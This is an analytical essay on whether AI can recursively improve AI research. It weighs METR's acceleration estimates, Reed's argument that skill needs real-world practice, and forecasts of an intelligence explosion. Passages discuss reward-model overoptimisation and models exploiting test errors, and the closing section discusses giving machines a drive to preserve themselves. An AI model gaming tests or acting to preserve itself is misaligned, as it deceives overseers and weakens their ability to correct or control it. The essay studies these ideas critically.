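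Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the speed-up. If AI lets researchers come up with more experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing to run them. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With research computing unchanged, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing has also doubled, twice the labour is enough. Allowing for growth in research computing, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but computing for experiments is a separate budget.

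The other explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models, which practise on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's models did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why this should be seen as anything more than the same one-off jump arriving later. Each company has sped up once, and the industry's most advanced models are not improving four times as fast as before. This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every company's models. It also fits METR's own view that AI was not the main cause of the speed-up at first, though it doesn't account for the redacted evidence that AI is the main cause now.

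If METR's finding is even roughly right, it overturns Naam's observation that nothing was accelerating. The loop would still need to be stronger to sustain itself, but by roughly 2.5 to 4.4 times rather than 5 to 10. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by 1.67. In steady growth, this corresponds to a loop strength of 0.4. The 1.4 estimate gives about 0.23. These are rough calculations from one year at one company. They could overstate the loop's strength, because a company that has just acquired capable agents gets a burst of progress. But AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, so the loop may also become much stronger.

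The finding also gives him some support. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much extra research labour a doubling in the pace of progress implies. Capability depends on software and training compute, and only software has sped up, so software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so her guess for today is around 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

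Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if her estimate is right, it took more than three doublings of labour to double the pace of progress. Those are the steep diminishing returns that Naam describes. The loop could still run away if each gain in capability multiplies research labour by enough to offset these diminishing returns.

### OpenAI's falling loss

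On 22 November OpenAI published the loss after pretraining for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures are natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty about the next fragment of code shrank by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has shrunk by about 14% a year since.

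Seven is much larger than two, but it is weaker evidence about self-improvement. It is large partly because progress was very slow at the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between had come from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a mundane explanation that METR should have ruled out first. According to this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, and two years of ordinary human research took effect at once on a large stock of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the spring model similarly. Spreading the fall since February over the two preceding years as well gives a rate of roughly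 0.06 a year, less than half the headline rate.

The measure is also in doubt. The held-out sample was small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and stressed that loss does not take into account reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. More awkwardly, broad indices of capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use a long stretch of output.

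The loss data show that pretraining has not run out of improvements, which counts against any general claim of sharply diminishing returns. They provide very little evidence about whether AI made those improvements, which is the subject of Naam's estimate.

### Patel's step from theorems to training runs

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about this in the autumn of 2026, mainly because of mathematics. Ord had argued that AI can prove theorems but has shown little ability to ask good questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas an AI company wants a training recipe that works and hardly cares whether anyone understands why. Deep learning has advanced for fifteen years with little new theory. Progress comes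 from persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, and AI has a great deal of both. Patel cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

Patel answered some of his critics eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who uses AI at work every day, had said he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but he claims that AI research is one of the exceptions and that progress there leads to AI that is better in general, as when GPT-6 turned out better than GPT-3 at nearly any task.

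Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a score before a machine can improve it, and that turning a vague goal into a score the machine can't cheat is most of the work of building AI. Patel answered that good scores already exist, such as loss on unseen text. Others might be how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can arrive at general relativity. He added that real advances tend to help with tasks beyond the one they were designed for. The transformer, for example, was invented to improve translation but also worked for images.

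She also asked where the training data would come from. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and artificially generate text. Patel says machine learning specialists do that work, so an AI that can replace them can do it too. This is a fair answer for pretraining, but it is less convincing for the later stages, where somebody has to build practice tasks for law or engineering and know what a good result looks like.

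METR's tests support the harder half of Cindy Wu's objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update of 20 November in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Designing an evaluation means defining a score, and METR's staff did not judge any of the results useful. Passing a test written by someone else does not guarantee acceptable work either. METR's *Notes* summarise a finding from March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automatic tests.

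Patel's comparison tends to hide another difference between AI research and mathematics. Both fields have checks that are hard to dispute, but only those in mathematics are quick and inexpensive. A proof checker handles a short proof in seconds, while a new training method needs a training run, and the most informative runs are the largest. Patel's comparison of data with designs used up to about $100,000 worth of computing to answer one question. Testing an idea in AI research takes more time and money than checking a proof in Lean but less than a drug trial, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates in effect place it at different points in that range.

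Nathan Lambert, who has led the training of open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts that AI speeds up his field but doubts that the gains compound. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement". He argues that agents are good at improving a single metric, but a leading model is a compromise between many goals, and improving one often damages another. Adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns. People also have to decide which team gets the chips, and faster coding doesn't speed up a company's internal politics. METR's evidence that Anthropic did speed up counts against the stronger forms of this view, but it doesn't refute Lambert, since a process can double in speed even if something is lost at every step.

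### Two forecasts

In late November, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave numerical estimates for the feedback loop in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, was one of the researchers who estimated r in 2024, and Kokotajlo is one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a rapid takeoff. They trace their disagreement to the possibility of an explosion in software alone, in which better AIs use a fixed pool of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress fit into perhaps six months.

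Erdil gives an intelligence explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence does not support a higher figure. His median date for AI that can do all human work is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that faster progress would then quickly remove other weaknesses, such as how much data today's models need to learn.

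The two forecasts are closer than they look. Changing r from 0.9 to 1.1, or σ from 0.8 to 1, would move a reasonable person from one to the other, and nobody can measure either number that precisely. Erdil also expects a lot of ordinary progress, even though he doubts there will be an explosion. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots folding laundry at about human speed.

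## An AI confined to a data centre: whether skill needs contact with real tasks

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how fast AI can improve AI research. Tom Reed is willing to suppose that AI will soon do all of that research, but disputes what it would achieve. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a data centre full of automated researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company, because they would lack the practice that comes only from slow and expensive contact with the real world.

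Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he doubts that the world will look normal in fifty years. He expects AI to get the missing practice when companies deploy it on real tasks for users outside their own laboratories. He would be very glad to be right, and advises readers to discount his argument for that reason.

### Reed's argument in steps

1. Most skills come only from practising them.
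2. For most tasks, AI companies do not have data on which a model could practise.
3. Learning more from each example does not help, because for most tasks there are no examples.
4. Simulated practice does not help either. Automated researchers cannot tell whether a model has succeeded at a task they do not yet understand. Some of the data also depend on the preferences of people in a market, which nobody can know in advance.
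5. So the data will appear only as AI goes to work across the economy.

Conclusion: automating AI research will not quickly produce a machine that outdoes people in every field.

Reed makes an exception for programming, and for some legal and marketing work, because an AI company needs these services and can practise on its own business. He also considers a company that builds factories and has the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this may well happen, but that it would be slow and expensive, so the explosion would still be limited by the pace of work in the outside world.

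### Goodhart's law

The essay takes its title from Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, who wrote in 1975 about measures of the money supply and observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Reed uses the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. He thinks an isolated AI that improved itself against tests would keep getting better at the tests while its real ability fell behind.

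The law covers two effects, and only one of them is bad enough for Reed's conclusion. Suppose a company makes many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score. Each score is the model's real ability plus some error. If ability and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, with spreads a and e, then on average:

real lead = lead on the test × a² ÷ (a² + e²)

Half of the winner's lead is real when ability and test error have equal spreads, but only a fifth is real when the error's spread is twice as large. The test exaggerates progress, but the company still makes some, and it makes more when it picks from more versions.

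The worse effect appears when a model learns to exploit the errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One large model played the part of the true judge. Smaller models learned to imitate its verdicts, and the researchers then picked out answers that the imitations liked. The true judge's score followed a simple curve:

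true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants. The true score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising. Imitations trained on more of the true judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the answers could improve further before the true score began to fall.

That result supports Reed's worry about isolation. It also suggests that a developer could get more training from limited real feedback by collecting some verdicts, training against an imitation of them, and stopping to collect more before the imitation fails.

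### Chess commentary and chess games

Reed compares the way companies train language models to teaching a machine chess from commentary instead of games. A model that learns from commentary is rewarded for writing what the commentator wrote. If White can win the queen in three moves, but the commentator overlooks this and praises a quiet pawn move, the model scores best by praising the pawn move too. It gets no feedback from playing the move.

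A model that learns from games makes a move, faces a reply and eventually wins or loses. If a pawn move keeps turning winning positions into losses, the model plays it less often, without anyone having to explain why the move is bad. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, starting with only the rules. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need about 15,000 years to play that many.

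Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet has commentary on the work but not records of the work itself. It has plenty of advice on negotiating but hardly any complete records of negotiations, with every offer and its result. His own example is the card game Dominion, where he found that Claude could write compellingly about strategy but wasn't great at choosing one. Programming is different because the text of a program is the finished work, and a computer can run it.

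The comparison is good, though chess is an awkward choice because the web also contains millions of chess games in written notation. In 2023 hobbyists found that one of OpenAI's text-trained models could play about as well as a decent club player. So for any job, it is useful to ask whether the people doing it have recorded what they tried and how it turned out. Hospitals, courts and stock exchanges have long kept such records, but managers and diplomats mostly haven't, or have kept them private.

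### Adding skills one at a time

Reed supports his first premise, that skill needs practice, by pointing to how uneven AI models' abilities are. He notes that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being anywhere near able to practise law. He thinks models become good at whatever they get the chance to practise. Much of their recent progress comes from training environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, says one engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single failure someone has noticed in a leading model.

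In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) used the same practice as evidence against short timelines. He pointed out that AI companies were paying for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI was not close if they weren't. Some people said the companies only needed to build an automated AI researcher, which would solve learning later. Patel replied that the companies would then hardly need to teach the model to make PowerPoint slides.

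A biologist at a dinner gave Patel his best example. Part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, which was that the biologist is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each part of her job. A model would need another round of training for a laboratory that prepares its slides differently, and another for the biologist's next small task.

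Working one skill at a time could still be quick. The US government's catalogue of occupations lists about 19,000 tasks. If an environment for each task took one engineer a week to build, the full set would take about 400 years of work, which 400 engineers could finish in one year. Even a hundred environments per task would cost perhaps $20 billion, at half a million dollars per engineer per year, which is small beside what the industry spends on chips. Patel's example casts doubt on this calculation, because there is no fixed list to work through if every laboratory's slides count as a separate task and the tasks change from week to week.

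Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, defended the other side in a debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He thinks environments have improved mainly because companies know better which ones to build and use AI to build them, and that paying more human experts mattered much less. He guesses that companies spend ten to twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5% of economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. Patel is right that a small share of spending doesn't prove something is unimportant, but Greenblatt's claim was about the margin. He thinks companies could have done without the last couple of doublings in expert data and hardly noticed.

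Patel has since shortened his timeline, but he still thinks that the models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos.

### Learning from no examples

People who expect an intelligence explosion often argue that today's models learn inefficiently. A person can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, so they think there must be much better learning methods for automated researchers to find. Reed replies that better methods don't help when there is no data to learn from, because any multiple of zero is still zero. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He says AI companies now face the same lack of existing data for most tasks.

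The reply is correct about the case with zero examples, but it leaves out how much more a better learner can gain from a few. A learner that needs 10,000 attempts at a task has to be deployed on a large scale before it becomes competent. One that needs three could become competent within a day. Both need contact with the task, but only the first needs the years of deployment that Reed predicts.

People also do important things they have never practised, such as winning a presidential election. Most new presidents have won smaller elections, others have commanded armies or run businesses, and enough of that experience carries over. So the premise that skill needs practice is true only if practice at related tasks counts, which leaves open how closely related the tasks have to be.

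Greenblatt proposes training a model on a huge variety of artificial situations in which it has to work out what is going on, learn quickly from feedback and manage limited resources, and in which mistakes leave it worse off. He expects the general skill of picking things up to carry over to a job at the chipmaker TSMC that the training did not include. Patel objected that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would fail. Greenblatt answered that someone good at learning new fields, with time to study, practise and talk to people, would do fairly well, because most fields are shallower than they look.

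His evidence comes from large programs that a model has never seen. He estimates that in an hour a current model can understand one about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Earlier models understood one about as well as a person who had spent a day on it. These are one expert's impressions, from the field with the most training data, but they concern learning on the spot, and Reed's argument depends most on AI lacking that ability.

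Reed doubts that isolated researchers could perfect such a learner, since they would have no real problems on which to compare learning methods. That seems too strong, because they could test a method on old scientific data, games or recently written programs, all new to the model. It is uncertain whether those tests would identify the method that works best in a hospital or a ministry.

Learning from deployment has its own difficulties. In a panel discussion reported by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten said that after hundreds of small updates a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Deploying an AI on real tasks would therefore give it experience, but wouldn't ensure that it could learn from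 that experience.

### When the test and the customer disagree

The best evidence for Reed's claim that an isolated system could not judge its own progress comes from programming. He cites METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. The tests checked whether a change fixed the bug, while the maintainers also considered whether it was readable, followed the project's conventions and left other code working. The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human programmers normally can, so some of the rejected changes were probably close to acceptable.

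A benchmark can also err in the other direction by rejecting correct solutions, as OpenAI found with many of the tests it audited in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) records OpenAI's announcement in February that it no longer considered the benchmark useful, partly because models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that improved itself against such a benchmark would also learn to satisfy the faulty tests.

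Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, tried to close the gap with FrontierCode 2.0, a test released in October that grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. This result isn't directly comparable to METR's finding of about half, because the tasks are different. But the leading model still falls short about half the time on this stricter test, in the field where AI has had the most data and the most users. This supports Reed's argument about tests but slightly weakens the case for his remedy, since wide deployment hasn't yet closed the gap either.

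FrontierCode also shows a way around part of his premise. Once maintainers have explained what they accept, a developer can build their standards into an automatic grader. Like the structures in the Protein Data Bank, their judgments take a lot of work to collect but very little to reuse. Goodhart's law will apply to the new grader too, so someone will have to consult the maintainers again from time to time.

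This is much harder for long tasks. Greenblatt and Patel discussed GPT-4.5, a very large model that people at OpenAI reportedly found disappointing. Patel says the people at OpenAI discovered this by trying to use it. He argued that running a business for a year does not fit into an artificial environment, so an automated researcher may not learn that its new model is bad at it. Reed, borrowing from the blogger Scott Alexander, reaches the same conclusion about restaurants, arguing that the only test that would show whether a model can run one is to have it open one.

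### Preferences that do not exist yet

Reed's more ambitious argument against simulation comes from economics. He calls it Hayekian but adds that Ludwig von Mises made the point first, in a 1920 essay on whether a socialist state could calculate without markets.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and everyone who uses tin economises, without needing to know about the mine. On this argument the knowledge already exists, so a machine with enough sensors and access to enough private records might in principle gather it. Reed needs the stronger claim Hayek made in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, that competition reveals facts nobody would have known without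 it. A shopper may not know what she would pay for a product until she sees it in a shop beside a rival product, after her neighbour has bought one.

There is good experimental support for this. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website where some 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided most of the visitors among eight separate copies of the site, each showing how often its own visitors had downloaded each song. The same songs did very differently across the copies. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the rest could have almost any result. A perfect model of each listener's taste would not have predicted the hit, because the hit depended on who happened to click first.

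But this kind of unpredictability also limits deployed systems. An AI that had watched seven of the copies could not have predicted the winner in the eighth. Its advantage would be that it could follow the early downloads and react to them, as any record company could.

The board game Diplomacy provides a more direct test of simulated people. Seven players command the armies of Europe before the First World War, and nobody can win without allies. For *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), researchers at Meta trained a program entirely by having it play against copies of itself. It played a two-player version better than people do, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human games. The copies had settled on their own conventions about whom to trust, much as different countries have settled on different sides of the road for driving.

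Reed describes something similar from playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

In 2022 Meta's next program, Cicero, learned from the moves and messages in tens of thousands of games that people had played online, and finished in the top tenth of players in a league. As Reed would expect, it needed information about human beings, but records of past games were enough, and Meta did not have to release an earlier version to the public first. His point about preferences therefore holds better where people are reacting to something new than where they behave much as they have before.

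### Diagnosis and forecasting

If Reed is right, AI should be weak in fields where few people have deployed it. Two results from the second half of 2026 seem to contradict this prediction.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to question the patient and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly and the physicians, who could consult reference works, 36%. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

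The system reached this level without treating patients. It could draw on medical writing, including the published case histories that doctors use to teach one another. A case history gives the symptoms, the tests in the order they were run, and the diagnosis, so it is much closer to the record of a chess game than to commentary on one. Real doctors and patients produced those records over about a century. Reed's claim that the data do not exist therefore fails for diagnosis, but his broader claim that someone has to do the work of producing them still holds.

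The simulation leaves out much of a doctor's work. In the version that Microsoft described in 2025, a language model answered questions from the case file and made up plausible results for any test the original doctors had not ordered. It did not reproduce patients who forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or walk out. Journals also choose cases with a definite and interesting answer, so these cases barely test whether a doctor can recognise that nothing much is wrong. The comparison with generalists is also limited, because they would not normally face the hardest cases alone. The result shows great skill at diagnosing from findings, but it would take a trial in clinics to show how much of that skill remains when someone has to obtain the findings from a frightened patient.

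Forecasting is a harder case for Reed because nobody can game the score. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The questions were about events that had not yet happened, so no model could have memorised the answers.

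The forecasting systems also had data to learn from. People have written a great deal about how past events turned out, and forecasting sites hold thousands of old questions with known answers. A developer can hide the answers and score a model on them overnight. The competing systems could also look up current news, so they were not fully cut off from the outside world. Still, without a long period of work in government or business, they have caught up with professionals at predicting what people will do. This is a real problem for the claim that human choices cannot be simulated.

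Predicting people's choices accurately doesn't show that a forecaster can influence them. A forecaster who correctly gives a bill a 30% chance of passing may have no idea how to raise it to 60%. There are many more records of predictions than of attempts to change the outcome, because anyone can make a prediction and wait. When someone does try to change the outcome, it is usually impossible to know what would have happened otherwise.

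### Out of the data centre

Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, disagrees with Reed about how dangerous an isolated system could be. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Christiano expects such a system to learn well from real-world experience when it gets some. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

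How long the learning would take depends on the task. Copies can make many attempts at once, but they need the results of those attempts before they can make improved ones. The table assumes that a system needs ten rounds of attempts.

| Task | One attempt | Ten rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service call | 10 minutes | Under 2 hours |
| Selling a company | 6 months | 5 years |
| Running a new restaurant for a year | 1 year | 10 years |
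| Winning a US presidential election | 4 years | 40 years |

Isolation would hardly matter for calls, since the system could catch up within hours. A thousand copies could open a thousand restaurants, but the second round would still start a year later. Human competitors wait just as long, though, so the system does not need ten rounds to overtake them if it brings more from its training to the first attempt than they bring from their experience.

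Greenblatt adds that an AI might not need these skills. Someone who arrived in the eighteenth century able to build steamships, telegraphs and machine guns would not have had to be good at parliamentary politics. If automated researchers could design better chips, factories and robots, he thinks they could transform the world even if they were poor negotiators. This is a strong reply to anyone who finds Reed's argument reassuring. The researchers would still need experiments, since new factories and robots fail in ways that nobody predicted, but those failures are easier to measure than the effect of a political speech.

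In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra suggested testing this by watching how well training on easily collected data, such as games, simulations and a company's internal use, carries over to messier tasks like booking flights. The evidence so far is mixed. General-purpose models have become surprisingly good at controlling robots, and Greenblatt finds it difficult to name a kind of thinking that has not improved a lot since GPT-4, even where answers can't be checked automatically. But Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thought that if there is no explosion by 2036, the most likely reason is a lasting gap between simulation and reality. He said on the panel with O'Neill that an AI could do brilliantly on every benchmark and never quite manage real-world tasks.

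In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tom Davidson doubts that either a shortage of data or an AI that excels only in the laboratory would be enough to stop an explosion. The same discussion covers an obstacle to resolving the question, which is that the most useful data are inside the AI companies.

### Machines that learn from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, accept much of Reed's diagnosis and treat it as a research plan. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that learning from human writing was nearing its limits in mathematics, programming and science, because a system that imitates people cannot easily discover what people do not know. They proposed that future systems learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

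Their design differs from a chatbot in four ways. The system would live through one long stream of experience, perhaps for years, instead of a series of short conversations. It would act on the world through software, instruments and machines as well as through words. It would plan in whatever terms worked best, which might not resemble human reasoning. Its rewards would depend on the results of its actions. For a cake recipe, that would mean a report from someone who had eaten the cake, because someone who has only read the recipe is guessing whether the cake will be good.

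The reward is the hardest part, because any single measurement can stop tracking the goal once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An assistant that tries to improve someone's fitness by raising their daily step count might encourage them to walk on a broken ankle. Silver and Sutton suggest that the system should learn which combination of measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps, best predicts whether the user is satisfied, and adjust the combination when the user complains. This lets the user's judgement guide the system without asking for it at every step, though it would work less well when the user is wrong to be satisfied.

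They also thought self-improvement might be naturally slowed because learning from the physical world takes as long as the world takes to respond. Most critics of the singularity would accept this. The delay slows a system that learns from patients much more than one that learns from software. A company that follows their plan will try to reduce this effect by giving its systems as much experience as possible, as early as it can.

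In an essay of December 2025, Patel imagined copies of a model doing different jobs while the developer combines what they learn into one shared model. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. If so, a company might get most of the benefit from a modest deployment, and the argument would not need Reed's requirement that AI be at work throughout the economy.

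### The economic version

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related claim about whole economies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and distinguished progress in AI methods from building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, and they think it will also slow improvements in the technology itself. Self-driving cars, for example, become safer by driving on many roads, but they have to be fairly safe before anyone allows that.

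Narayanan most recently stated their position in September 2026, in response to Anthropic's figures on how much of the company's research AI was leading. He described a chain that goes from delegating a task to automating it, then to automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and finally an intelligence explosion, and he denied that any step guarantees the next. He cites software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code and release new versions somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He predicts that people will keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, and that this work will remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task anyone can specify. He would like it to stay that way because it gives people more chances to stay in control.

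METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, which suggests that automating tasks has already led to faster progress at one company. Narayanan warned that real progress often becomes clear only in retrospect, and a doubling on well-specified tasks may not double what users gain. Still, the effect is larger than one would expect from his software precedent.

Patel objects to the comparison with electricity. He argued in 2025 that a skilled immigrant can join a company and be useful within weeks, without anyone rebuilding the office. If AI models were as capable, companies would take them on even faster, since a model can read all of a firm's documents in minutes. Slow adoption would then be a sign that the models still lack something. This explanation is hard to separate from the one based on electricity, because what the models lack may be knowledge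 of a particular workplace that they could pick up only by working there.

National statistics do not separate them either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, which is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the past two years. This should disappoint anyone who expected AI to have transformed ordinary work by now, but the figure could still include a smaller gain from AI. If AI had made a tenth of all working hours 30% more productive over three years, it would have added only about one percentage point a year to growth, and growth varies by that much for other reasons.

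The figure is even weaker evidence about an explosion inside a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow growth because organisations change slowly. People who fear a sudden takeoff also expect fairly ordinary growth until shortly before it happens, because the system would be improving itself before it did much work for anyone else.

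## Machines with something to lose: cost as a source of meaning and restraint

Reed, Silver and Sutton all want AI to learn from the consequences of its actions, but under their proposals other people bear the losses. If an AI ruins a restaurant, the owner loses money and the AI can go on to run another. Some researchers would have the machine bear physical costs itself, for different reasons. Some believe that a machine can understand what it is doing only if things can go well or badly for it. Others want computers that use far less energy, even if a computer loses what it has learned when its hardware fails. A few writers on internet forums suggest that a body or a limited energy supply would keep an AI under human control. People often combine these ideas, but a machine could save energy without caring about anything, and one that cared about its own survival might be very hard to control.

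### What a thermostat lacks

Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps its temperature, chemical balance and other conditions within the limits it can survive. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose robots that do something similar. They point out that people usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals these are. They think an intelligent agent needs an overriding goal of its own, which is to preserve itself. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains how this might work:

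1. Engineers build the robot from soft materials containing sensors, so that it can detect a cut in its skin.
2. The robot tracks its own condition as well as its surroundings, and uses deep learning to relate the two.
3. It judges its actions by whether they keep its condition within safe limits. These signals are its equivalent of feelings.
4. Because it has to protect itself in situations that nobody foresaw, it learns to solve new problems, and may eventually develop something like human general intelligence.

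The last step is speculative. Man and Damasio support it by arguing that advanced human thought grew out of the need to keep a body alive. As with Brooks's argument from evolution, this could be true of people but not of machines.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argued that giving a robot needs would not be enough. A thermostat regulates temperature, but the goal belongs to whoever set the dial. They discuss a robot whose designer added two inputs and called them hunger and thirst. The inputs change how the robot behaves, but the names mean something only to the people watching it.

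Froese and Ziemke take their alternative from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared organisms with machines that steer by feedback. Such a machine exists whether or not it is running. A robot with a flat battery, for example, is still the same robot and will work again once charged. But for an organism, "to be going is its very existence". A cell's chemistry builds its membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting apart. If this activity stops, the cell soon ceases to exist. Froese and Ziemke call such an existence precarious, because the system has to keep rebuilding itself under conditions that tend to break it down.

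They set two requirements for what they call enactive AI:

- Self-production: the system has to create and maintain its own identity, as a cell does.
- Adaptivity: it has to notice when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to turn back.

A system that produced itself but could not adapt would have only one standard, survival, so anything that did not kill it would be equally good. Adaptivity allows some situations to be better than others. Self-production also goes further than ordinary homeostasis, which protects a few chosen quantities but does not protect the regulating mechanism from damage. A self-producing system would repair that mechanism too.

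Froese and Ziemke call self-production the hard problem of enactive AI. An engineer cannot assemble such a system directly, but has to create conditions in which one will form by itself. They also admit that precariousness does not logically guarantee a meaningful point of view, and ask readers to judge the idea by how coherent the whole theory is. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it provides no test that a machine could pass or fail.

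### Machines that have needs

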